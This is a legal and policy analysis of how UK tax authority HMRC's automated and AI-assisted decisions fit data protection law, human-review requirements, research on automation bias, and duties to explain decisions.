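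The use of data must also be necessary for the task. It need not be indispensable, but HMRC would fail the test if it could reasonably do the job in a less intrusive way or with less personal data. The ICO says that speed and consistency are not enough on their own to make automated decisions necessary, though these are the two benefits of automation that governments mention most. HMRC would have to show that the automation helps it collect the right amount of tax. This is easy for penalty notices, but may be harder for a model that uses a wide range of data for a small gain in accuracy.

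Data minimisation, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary, raises a similar difficulty. A programmer writing a late-filing rule knows that it needs a deadline and a filing date, but the developers of a machine-learning model can't be sure in advance which data it will need. HMRC could test a model without a particular data source and drop the source if the model works as well. In *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), the ICO recommends deleting any special category data that a system receives or infers but does not need, and keeping retention periods under review.

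HMRC should work through these questions in a data protection impact assessment. This document sets out what an organisation plans to do with personal data, why this is necessary and proportionate, what the risks to people are and how the organisation will reduce them. It is compulsory when an organisation evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results, even if those decisions are not solely automated. A model that scores millions of tax returns would therefore need an assessment even if an officer chose every case. This is one of the few duties HMRC can't avoid by putting a human in the loop. If the assessment shows a high risk that HMRC cannot reduce, HMRC must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data.

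### What the tax exemption removes

Tax authorities have a special exemption from parts of data protection law. Paragraph 2 of Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act covers personal data that an organisation processes for "the assessment or collection of a tax or duty". It can remove:

- the duty to tell people how the organisation uses their data
- the rights to see data, correct it, erase it, restrict its use, move it elsewhere and object to its use
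- the duty to tell people about a data breach
- the principles of fairness, transparency and purpose limitation (using data only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for)

The exemption applies only to the extent that complying would be likely to prejudice the assessment or collection of tax. HMRC could refuse to tell someone that a model has flagged their return if they might then destroy records. It would struggle to justify refusing to correct a misspelt name, because it would have to show that the correction was likely to reduce revenue.

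Paragraph 3 is aimed more directly at models. It applies when a government department's risk assessment system puts a person in a category for tax purposes. The department need not tell the person about the category, or disclose it on request, to the extent that doing so would stop the system from working effectively. This exemption may cover many of HMRC's risk scores.

Neither paragraph removes the four safeguards. The list in paragraph 2 ends at Article 21, the right to object, so it did not cover the old Article 22. Schedule 6 to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which fits Articles 22A to 22D into the existing legislation, did not add them to the list. HMRC must still have a lawful basis and carry out impact assessments. Data minimisation still applies, except where it overlaps with a right that the exemption removes.

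The separate part of the Data Protection Act that applies when HMRC investigates tax crime supports this reading. It allows investigators to withhold the four safeguards, for example where applying them would prejudice the detection of crime, but only if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Parliament made no such allowance for ordinary tax collection, and a court should be reluctant to invent one. Ministers could still create an exemption by regulations, because Article 23 of the UK GDPR allows restrictions on the new articles as it did on the old one.

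In practice the exemption may weaken the safeguard of information. HMRC would normally have to disclose the general logic of a system that makes solely automated significant decisions, but the exemption sometimes lets it refuse. It must still give "information about decisions" under Article 22C, but the article does not specify how much. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks for the factors that contributed to the decision, whether profiling was involved and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. HMRC might argue that it can give less where that much detail would help people evade detection, and so far only the draft guidance contradicts that argument.

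### Applying the test to the three decisions

**Decision A**, the £100 late-filing penalty, is plainly significant, and no human looks at it before the computer issues the notice. It is less clear that the computer makes a decision. The ICO's payment-card reasoning, which resembles HMRC's argument in *Donaldson*, implies that it does not, because the computer only applies a rule that people set.

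The ICO's other examples make this less certain. In one, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO says this is not a solely automated decision because the manager was involved. If counting late arrivals could never amount to a decision, the manager's review would not have mattered. The ICO also says a system does not need complex algorithms or AI to fall within the rules on automated decisions. In its privacy notice, HMRC treats changes to tax codes as automated decisions, although a computer can make them by applying rules.

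The ICO should settle this in its final guidance, because many automated decisions that taxpayers receive are of this kind. The answer may make little practical difference to the penalty itself, because the taxpayer can already appeal and claim a reasonable excuse, and HMRC could probably provide most of the safeguards through that process.

**Decision B**, selecting a return for enquiry because of a high risk score, involves profiling and so clearly counts as a decision. It is arguable whether it is significant. An enquiry does not change the tax due, and HMRC could call it a preliminary step, but the cost of going through one can be a serious burden for someone on a modest income. On the ICO's advice, HMRC should treat all selections as significant unless it can reliably identify the people who will not suffer such effects.

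The safeguards therefore depend on how much the officer is involved. If the officer's involvement is meaningful, Article 22C does not apply, and HMRC may be able to keep the score secret under paragraph 3 of Schedule 2. If the officer only approves the model's output, HMRC must give the taxpayer an account of the decision and a human review. HMRC therefore has a strong reason to describe the officer's role as meaningful.

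**Decision C**, reducing a penalty to reflect the quality of a disclosure, is clearly a significant decision. It stays outside Article 22C if an officer reads the disclosure and uses an AI summary as an aid. The ICO says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely to fall within the rules in most cases. That is because such a summary rarely has a significant effect, but one that an officer uses to set a penalty may. If the officer saw only the summary, the taxpayer could argue that the human involvement was not meaningful.

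Leaving Decision C to AI alone would be hard to justify. People who come forward often explain that illness or a bereavement stopped them dealing with their taxes, so the disclosure may contain health data. Article 22B would then forbid a solely automated decision unless the law required or authorised it, and HMRC would again need section 103 to cover AI.

### Was the reform a loss for taxpayers?

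Supporters of the reform believe it makes useful automation easier while keeping people's right to challenge the results. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* describes the new regime as more flexible. The ICO's impact assessment for the draft guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), lists faster decisions, more consistent application of rules and better fraud detection among the benefits. It cites an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. That estimate concerns the value of automation in general and isn't evidence that the old law hindered it, since the department was planning those systems under the old law.

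While the bill was before Parliament, critics objected that it removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, keeping it only for decisions involving special category data. They also objected that it let ministers redefine central terms. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 91% of UK adults also had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

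The change was smaller for HMRC than for a private company, because the old prohibition did not apply to decisions that the law authorised, and tax law authorised many. People subject to those decisions have arguably gained, because section 14 offered them notice and a reconsideration, and Article 22C adds express rights to make representations and contest the decision.

Taxpayers lose more protection where HMRC's legal authority is in doubt, as it is for its use of AI. Under the old law, a taxpayer whose discretionary penalty had been set by AI alone could have argued that no law authorised the decision and that it therefore breached Article 22. Today that argument is available only if the decision used special category data. In other cases the taxpayer would have to show that HMRC lacked a lawful basis, which is harder because the "public task" basis requires authority for the task, not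 for each use of data. Under the old rule, HMRC also had to find an exception before it automated a decision. Three of the four new safeguards help only people who respond after the decision, and some people who receive a wrong penalty will pay it without challenging it.

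## When does human review of an AI output count, and does it work?

HMRC does not have to provide the safeguards required for solely automated decisions if an officer takes a real part in each decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, warns that the duty to explain automated decisions clearly may discourage organisations from making them. The obvious way to avoid the duty is to add a human reviewer. The review must then meet the legal test, and it should also catch mistakes, but a review that meets the test may still miss most of them.

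### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The UK GDPR requires "meaningful" human involvement without saying what that is. In its draft guidance, the ICO sets out five criteria. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
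- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. The criteria are not exhaustive. The ICO sets no minimum time per case and no share of outputs that a reviewer should overturn, so an organisation can't show that it complies by meeting a numerical target.

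The rule on timing excludes some arrangements that organisations call oversight. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result, so no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. By the same reasoning, an HMRC officer who considers an appeal against an automatic penalty acts too late to make the penalty a human decision. A late reviewer does have the advantage of seeing more than the file, which is usually all a reviewer has before the decision. An older ICO blog post quotes European guidance that a review after the decision should cover any additional information the person has provided.

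Reviewers need the authority to override the system in practice as well as on paper. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) sets out the ICO's view that reviewers must feel confident that nobody will penalise them for doing so. An officer who has to justify departing from a risk score, but not following it, has an incentive to follow it. The ICO also wanted organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated.

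A reviewer who agrees with a model 98% of the time may be inattentive, or the model may be right that often. To find out which, the organisation can include some cases where it already knows the output is wrong and count how many the reviewer catches.

As for competence, the ICO's *Task 5*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, says that reviewers need training in the basics of machine learning and in the limitations, benefits and risks of AI and decision-support tools. Officers can learn from this training that models make mistakes, but not whether the model has made one in the return they are reviewing. The ICO accepts that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge its results. The last two criteria therefore become harder to meet the more a decision depends on a model.

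### Decision support that decided

The ICO has looked at how organisations apply the idea in recruitment. It dealt with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may well have been more careful than most.

Most of the employers believed that their automated tools only supported decisions. The ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on the exercise, that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. A typical tool analysed a candidate's written answers or skills tests and scored how well the candidate fitted the job. Hiring managers then had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went through to the next stage, so formally a person made each decision.

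The ICO often saw evidence that managers had so many applications that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of everyone's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but reads only the green candidates' answers and perhaps some of the amber ones, and glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. Low-scoring candidates can therefore get a solely automated decision while others applying for the same job get one with meaningful human review.

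The ICO does not say how many of the employers fell short, but it cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 human resources professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO says employers can either apply the legal safeguards or reorganise the work so that somebody is meaningfully involved in every decision about a candidate.

Recruiters concentrate on the candidates their system ranks highly, whereas tax officers concentrate on the returns theirs flags as risky. This difference favours taxpayers, because an officer at least opens the files of the people who stand to lose. But tax officers, like recruiters, can have more cases than they have time to review. An officer in that position might start at the top of the list and open enquiries until the time runs out. The score would then determine who was investigated, even though an officer signed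 every notice.

### Nathwani's objections

Nathwani doubts that a human in the loop can protect taxpayers, even when the authority intends it to. If officers merely vet the AI's decisions, the volume of cases and the sophistication of the technology may make them reluctant to overturn those decisions. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

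He also argues that an officer who reviews a black-box model cannot know why it gave more weight to one fact than another, or whether its developers left out something relevant. The officer can think of a plausible reason for the result, but the model may have produced it in a different way. The officer may therefore approve a bad result because it is easy to justify.

HMRC could avoid both problems by having officers decide every case afresh. Nathwani calls this a waste of public resources, since officers would repeat the AI's work. It would also bring back the variation between officers that automation was supposed to remove.

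The objection about waste is strong against reviewing **Decision C**, the reduction of a penalty to reflect the quality of a disclosure, because the AI saves no work if an officer reconsiders every penalty it sets. The objection is weak against reviewing **Decision B**, the selection of a return for enquiry. If the AI picks a few thousand returns out of 100,000, an officer can study each of them closely and still never open the rest.

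Nathwani argues that a biased officer can decide only so many cases, but an AI that replaces officers applies its mistakes to everyone, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scandal and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A manager or a tribunal can also at least ask an officer for reasons. Both points are replies to people who say that officials have always had biases and opaque reasons of their own, and that nobody proposes to abolish officials.

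### A flag without reasons

These objections combine in a system that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used, the Universal Credit advances model. People who claim Universal Credit can apply for an advance to live on before their first payment. The model sorts these applications and flags some for a caseworker to review. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, described the arrangement in an April 2024 letter threatening DWP with a court claim on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, another charity. Based on DWP's public statements, the Public Law Project believed that the model does not explain why it has flagged a case, and that caseworkers must then review the whole application thoroughly. Nathwani, who reports the letter, takes no view on how strong the claim was.

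A flag that gives no reason has some merit, because the caseworker has no machine-made argument to agree with and must look for evidence in the file. If the system displayed "inconsistent address history", the caseworker might check only the address.

But a caseworker who knows only that the model flagged an application doesn't know what would clear the applicant. If the model flagged it because of a harmless coincidence, such as several claimants sharing a hostel's address, the caseworker can't recognise the mistake without knowing that the address was the cause. They may keep looking until they find something, or ask for more documents to be safe. Meanwhile the applicant, who has said they need money now, is left waiting. A department could reduce the suspicion that comes with a flag by mixing in applications chosen at random, without telling caseworkers which are which. The random cases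 would also let the department measure how much better the model does than chance.

### What the experiments found

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias. Participants made a decision about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345, all civil servants. In all three, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

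This result does not show that human review works, because the experiments compared an algorithm's advice with an expert's, and people may have deferred too much to both. In the second experiment, participants followed a prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

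In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He concluded from the existing research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and leave the front-line official to take the blame. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to open that evidence to public review. HMRC's assurance contains no such evidence.

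Experiments with professionals give his argument some support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but still misclassified more than half when the suggestion was wrong.

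In a larger experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer sees one case at a time, and this kind of discrimination usually shows only when someone compares hundreds of cases.

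Reviewers are also less likely to reject an AI's suggestion when doing so takes more work. Jacob Beck and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to supply the right answer whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many offices unintentionally create the same problem by letting reviewers agree with one click but requiring a written note to disagree. In the experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it.

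Human review has also worked in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that although nobody had told staff about the fault, they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, later found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

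Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, also made better decisions on cash bail than the algorithm advising them would have made alone, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues. In the trial it describes, judges saw the algorithm's risk score in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. Seeing the score did not make their decisions more accurate.

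The hotline staff and the judges probably did well because they knew things the model didn't. The staff, for example, had heard the caller. An HMRC officer is in a weaker position, because Connect may hold far more about a taxpayer than the officer has time to read. The officer's advantage is understanding what the facts mean, such as knowing that a builder's income often falls sharply in a wet winter.

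*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, fits this explanation. They pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used much weaker AI than today's, so the AI would now be the better of the two in more of these tasks. An authority that buys a better model should expect a reviewer to add less to its average accuracy, though it may still need the reviewer for unusual cases.

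None of these experiments involved tax officers, and several used members of the public who had nothing at stake. But they suggest that the officer's knowledge, the effort it takes to disagree with the model and the quality of the model all matter more than whether a human formally reviews the output.

### What a review costs and catches

Invented figures for **Decision B** illustrate how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose HMRC receives 100,000 returns, of which 2% are wrong, and a model flags 80% of the wrong returns and 5% of the correct ones.

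| | Wrong returns | Correct returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |

The model has classified 94.7% of the returns correctly, so HMRC could truthfully advertise it as about 95% accurate, but three-quarters of the returns it flags are correct. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. Correct returns are so much more common than wrong ones that flagging a small share of them by mistake produces more flags than catching a large share of the wrong ones. An officer who hears "95% accurate" and concludes that a flagged taxpayer is probably at fault is therefore mistaken.

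Suppose that officers review all 6,500 flags and correctly clear 60% of the 4,900 people whose returns were right. That spares 2,940 people an enquiry, but the other 1,960 still face one. Even if the officers clear none of the 1,600 wrong returns, more than half of the people facing an enquiry will have filed correct returns. If the officers also clear a tenth of the wrong returns, HMRC misses 160 cases it should have pursued.

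At two minutes a case, the review takes 217 hours, or about six weeks of one officer's time. At 20 minutes a case, it takes 2,167 hours, or more than a year, which gives a manager under pressure a reason to prefer the shorter review. But if the longer review raised the share of innocent people whom officers clear from 60% to 90%, the number wrongly pursued would fall from 1,960 to 490. HMRC would spend 1,950 extra hours to spare 1,470 people, or about 80 minutes for each. An enquiry into a correct return would probably take an officer longer than that, and it would also burden the taxpayer.

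HMRC could find out whether 20 minutes would achieve so much only by measuring it. It would have to know how many of the returns its officers pursued turned out to be correct, and how many of those they cleared were wrong. The second figure is harder to get because nobody investigates a return that an officer has cleared.

Reviewers who see only flagged returns cannot catch the 400 wrong returns that the model missed. Random checks like those German law requires would find some of them.

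### A summary in place of the evidence

In the example, the officer at least reads the return. Generative AI allows a weaker kind of review, in which the official reads only what the AI has written about the evidence. The Home Office has tried this with asylum claims. Its officials decide whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution, largely from a long interview and official notes about conditions in the person's country.

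The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, and Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises information about the applicant's country. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, reports from the evaluation that the first tool saved 23 minutes a case and the second 37 minutes. Savings of this size are worth having because 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision at the end of September 2025.

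In the pilot, 9% of the case summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. The opinion calls this worryingly high and treats it as a risk to claimants. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists checked every summary before the pilot used it and removed the faulty 9%, so no caseworker relied on one. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. The minister also said that the department had not yet rolled out the tool operationally, whereas the opinion was written on the understanding that it would go live in January 2026.

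The specialists' check protected the claimants in the pilot, but it also meant that the pilot couldn't test whether caseworkers notice a faulty summary. The Home Office concluded that the tools had no effect on the quality of decisions. According to the opinion, it seems to have tested this by comparing the proportions of outcomes in cases decided with and without the tools. But the proportion of refusals can stay the same even if different people are refused, so this comparison can't show whether each decision took account of the right facts. The department should have measured whether the summaries kept those facts, according to the opinion.

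Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to find. A careful reader may notice that a fabricated event seems odd, but nothing in a summary that leaves out an arrest shows that it is missing. The opinion cites research showing that language models can neglect the middle of a long text and struggle with what a speaker implies. The pilot summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple, so a caseworker who wanted to check a sentence had to search the whole interview.

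According to the opinion, it is hard to see how the tool saves time if caseworkers must still read the whole transcript, and if it does save time, they are probably relying on the summary. The Home Office said in reply to a freedom of information request that the tool does not remove the requirement to review the full transcript. In April 2026 the minister, Alex Norris, repeated that the department had designed the tool on the "human in the loop" principle and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

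The opinion somewhat overstates the dilemma, because a caseworker might read the transcript once and then use the summary to write up the decision without going through the interview again. That could save 23 minutes without skipping anything. But requiring caseworkers to read the transcript doesn't ensure that they do, just as training didn't ensure that hiring managers read the red candidates' answers. The opinion recommends clear guidance that nobody may rely on the summary alone, technical measures that make caseworkers view the original material, and a log of each step. It also recommends that the Home Office consider an index that lists the paragraphs where, for example, the person describes torture. An index can miss a paragraph too, but caseworkers who use it still read the claimant's own words.

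The lawyers currently understand that Home Office caseworkers still make the decisions and that the tools assist them. But they think it could be unlawful for a caseworker to rely on the summaries and neglect the evidence.

The same kind of omission could affect **Decision C**. Suppose the summary leaves out that a taxpayer offered their bank records before HMRC asked for them. An officer who relied on the summary could meet all the ICO's criteria except the one about taking the relevant data into account.

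### Deciding without seeing the AI's answer

Nathwani instead proposes that officers work independently of the AI for a limited period. When HMRC starts using an AI for discretionary decisions, officers would also decide a share of the same cases, say 50%, before HMRC told the taxpayers the result. Officers would see the same information as the AI but not its answer. HMRC would record and evaluate any differences between their decisions and the AI's, and compare the AI's performance with an acceptable error range that HMRC had published in advance.

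If the AI stayed within the range, the share would fall to perhaps 25% for a second period. If it passed again, annual audits would replace the parallel reviews. If it failed at either stage, HMRC's Commissioners would have to decide whether to retrain it, abandon it or carry on. HMRC would publish the length of each period and the share of cases in advance, and the results and the Commissioners' decisions afterwards.

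The proposal meets most of Nathwani's own objections to the human in the loop. Officers can't rubber-stamp an answer they haven't seen, and they don't need to guess at the AI's reasons to reach their own view. The duplicated work ends, and taxpayers then get whatever consistency the AI offers. The central idea also has experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than simply showing people the AI's explanation. Participants most disliked the designs that were most effective, which may be one reason few offices use them.

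When an officer and the AI disagree, either may be wrong. The government's AI incubator has pointed out, in a passage quoted by the Open Rights Group's lawyers, that no tool can beat human work if human work is the standard of perfection. Two careful officers may also disagree about the quality of a disclosure. HMRC would therefore need two officers to decide some cases separately, to learn how often officers disagree. If the AI disagreed with an officer in 8% of cases, it would look poor if officers disagreed with each other in 2% of cases, and rather good if they disagreed in 15%.

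Human review may cover too few cases from small groups of taxpayers to measure how often the AI makes mistakes about them. Of 10,000 decisions, officers would review 5,000 in the first period. If 1% of those concerned people with a particular uncommon circumstance, HMRC would have 50 cases from that group. An error rate of 2% would produce one mistake on average and a rate of 4% would produce two, a difference too small to tell the rates apart. Nathwani wants the annual audits to look specifically at under-represented taxpayers, but an audit would need to sample them more heavily than everyone else to detect such differences.

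Parallel review also fits poorly with data protection law, because it tests the system as a whole, whereas the ICO's test applies to each decision. In the first period, half the taxpayers would get a decision that no officer had looked at, and once the reviews stopped, everyone would. HMRC would owe all of them the safeguards for solely automated decisions. The reviewed decisions might also count as solely automated, because Nathwani does not specify whose answer the taxpayer receives when the officer and the AI disagree, and if it is the AI's, the officer has not influenced the decision.

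The method would also suit AI summaries. HMRC could have some officers decide from the full disclosure and others from the summary, then compare the reductions. The asylum pilot came close to such a comparison, but it removed the faulty summaries first.

The error range is the weakest part of the scheme. HMRC would set it, and the Commissioners could keep using an AI that had fallen outside the range twice if HMRC published the decision. The enforceable safeguards that Nathwani wants would at least let taxpayers insist on the testing and the publication.

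## What is an explanation of an AI-assisted decision, and can one be given?

HMRC promises that results will be explainable but does not specify who should be able to understand the explanation. A taxpayer wants to know whether the decision is right, whether it is worth challenging and what to do differently next year, so they need the facts of their own case in ordinary language. The officer who reviews a model's output needs more detail before the decision, namely which entries affected the score and how often scores like it are wrong.

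A tribunal needs the legal ground for the decision and the evidence for it. It has little use for the model's inner workings unless HMRC relies on the model's output as evidence. An auditor looks at thousands of decisions together and needs error rates, a description of the training data and a record of every change to the system. The source code might help the auditor a great deal, but most taxpayers would learn nothing from it.

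### The kinds of explanation

The fullest UK guidance is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO wrote with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It describes good practice but is not a statutory code, as its *Part 2* makes clear. The ICO put it under review when the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in 2025.

One chapter, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, separates outcome-based explanations, which account for one particular decision, from process-based explanations, which account for how an organisation designed, tested and governed the system. It also lists six types of explanation. Applied to **Decision B**, the selection of a return for enquiry because of a high risk score, they might look like this:

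| Type | About this return | About the system |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Which facts raised the score, and how | Why HMRC chose this kind of model |
| Data | Which figures HMRC used and where it got them | What data HMRC trained the model on |
| Fairness | Whether HMRC treated similar taxpayers alike | What HMRC did to find and reduce bias |
| Safety and performance | How reliable scores are for returns like this one | Error rates and monitoring |
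| Impact | What an enquiry may involve | How HMRC tracks the effects on taxpayers |
| Responsibility | Whom to contact for a review | Who built the model and who answers for it |

The ICO says a rationale helps people challenge reasoning they think is flawed, or change what they do if they accept it. Sometimes the output itself also needs explaining. A system that looks for financial fraud may produce only a number showing how far a person's transactions differ from everyone else's, which means nothing to the person concerned.

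Even when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the ICO expects the organisation to explain how and why that person reached their judgement with the AI's help.

Nathwani wants the law to require both outcome-based and process-based explanations from HMRC. For decisions that directly affect a taxpayer, he asks for an "outcome-based local rationale explanation", which covers the individual decision rather than the model's general behaviour. HMRC could prove it had tested a model on a million returns and still be unable to tell a shopkeeper why her return was picked.

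### When public law requires reasons

UK public bodies have no general common law duty to give reasons. The UK Supreme Court restated this in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a planning case, but accepted that fairness sometimes requires reasons even when no statute requires them. It cited *Doody*, where the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell life prisoners why he had set their minimum terms. A prisoner who knew only the facts of the offence and the length of the term had "virtually no means of ascertaining" whether the decision had gone wrong. A taxpayer who knows only that a model picked their return for an enquiry is in much the same position. However, an enquiry is far less serious than extra years in prison, and a court would take that into account.

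Some statutes go further. Benefits claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*. A tax officer who closes an enquiry must state an opinion on the return, but section 9A of the Taxes Management Act does not require reasons for opening an enquiry.

Bell (2019), in *Reason-Giving in Administrative Law*, studied challenges that the courts decided between 2014 and 2018 and found few in which a public body had given no reasons at all. She also found that common law fairness played only a limited part in testing whether the reasons were good enough.

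Where an authority has a duty to give reasons, the UK Supreme Court requires them to be intelligible and adequate, and to cover the main issues in dispute. The reasons can be short, but they must not leave real doubt about what the authority decided and why. A challenger must usually also show that poor reasons caused substantial prejudice. A notice that said only "the system rated you high risk" would not meet the Court's standard for reasons, but a notice could meet it without describing the algorithm.

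Reasons should also exist when the authority makes the decision. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) notes that courts resist new reasons that an official produces after a challenge, because even an honest official may shape them to fit the complaint. He thinks courts should in principle be readier to accept later reasons for automated decisions, since a system that had to give reasons immediately might lose its speed. But he thinks courts should still examine such reasons closely, especially if the responsible official cannot personally explain the result.

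The case for leniency seems weak for HMRC's own systems. At the moment of decision, a computer can store the data it used, the model version and the score at little cost. Sales himself lists a good audit trail among the advantages of automation.

Maxwell and Tomlinson, writing for the Legal Action Group, would apply the duty to explain to the system as well as the decision. They argue that fairness may require the state to explain in detail how the technology works, because a person may be unable to make a useful case to an official without knowing this.

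### How far the EU court went

Data protection law gives a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment settled that a credit score can itself be such a decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judgment left open how much the person may learn. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

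An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court noted that the information from the firm suggested her credit was good, which contradicted its assessment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from giving an explanation. If the real profile differed from the one the firm had described to her, the firm had to explain the difference.

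A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person affected by the decision may see. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), national law may not automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An organisation can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, even for a model that nobody understands, by changing a figure and running the model again. The judgment therefore sets strict requirements for honesty and clarity but does not outlaw black-box models.

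The ruling does not bind UK courts, though the UK GDPR kept the phrase it interprets. LOTI and Shoosmiths describe the UK duty in similar terms, as one to give clear and intelligible explanations of a decision's logic and consequences. For HMRC the right has two large gaps, because it covers only solely automated significant decisions and because the tax exemption can remove it. (The EU has a further right to explanation in Article 86 of its AI Act.)

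### Systems that people can read

Sales distinguishes three sources of opacity. An owner may hide a system's workings to protect intellectual property, the reader may not understand code, or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow. A court order can deal with the first problem, and an expert can explain the code to deal with the second. Only a different kind of model, or a method of probing the existing one, helps with the third.

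Rules-based software rarely has that problem, since it can print the rule it applied and the facts that triggered it, but its decisions can still confuse the people they affect. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, point out that much of the opacity in benefits systems comes from layers of regulation, frequent policy changes and office procedures that claimants never see. An HMRC decision could be similarly hard to understand if the software applied a correct rule to a wrong filing date from another database.

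Machine learning can also produce models that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a table of points. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that authorities should use such models for serious decisions. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on little more than a defendant's age and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. Nathwani accepts that a real duty to explain would probably limit HMRC to these "glass box" models at first.

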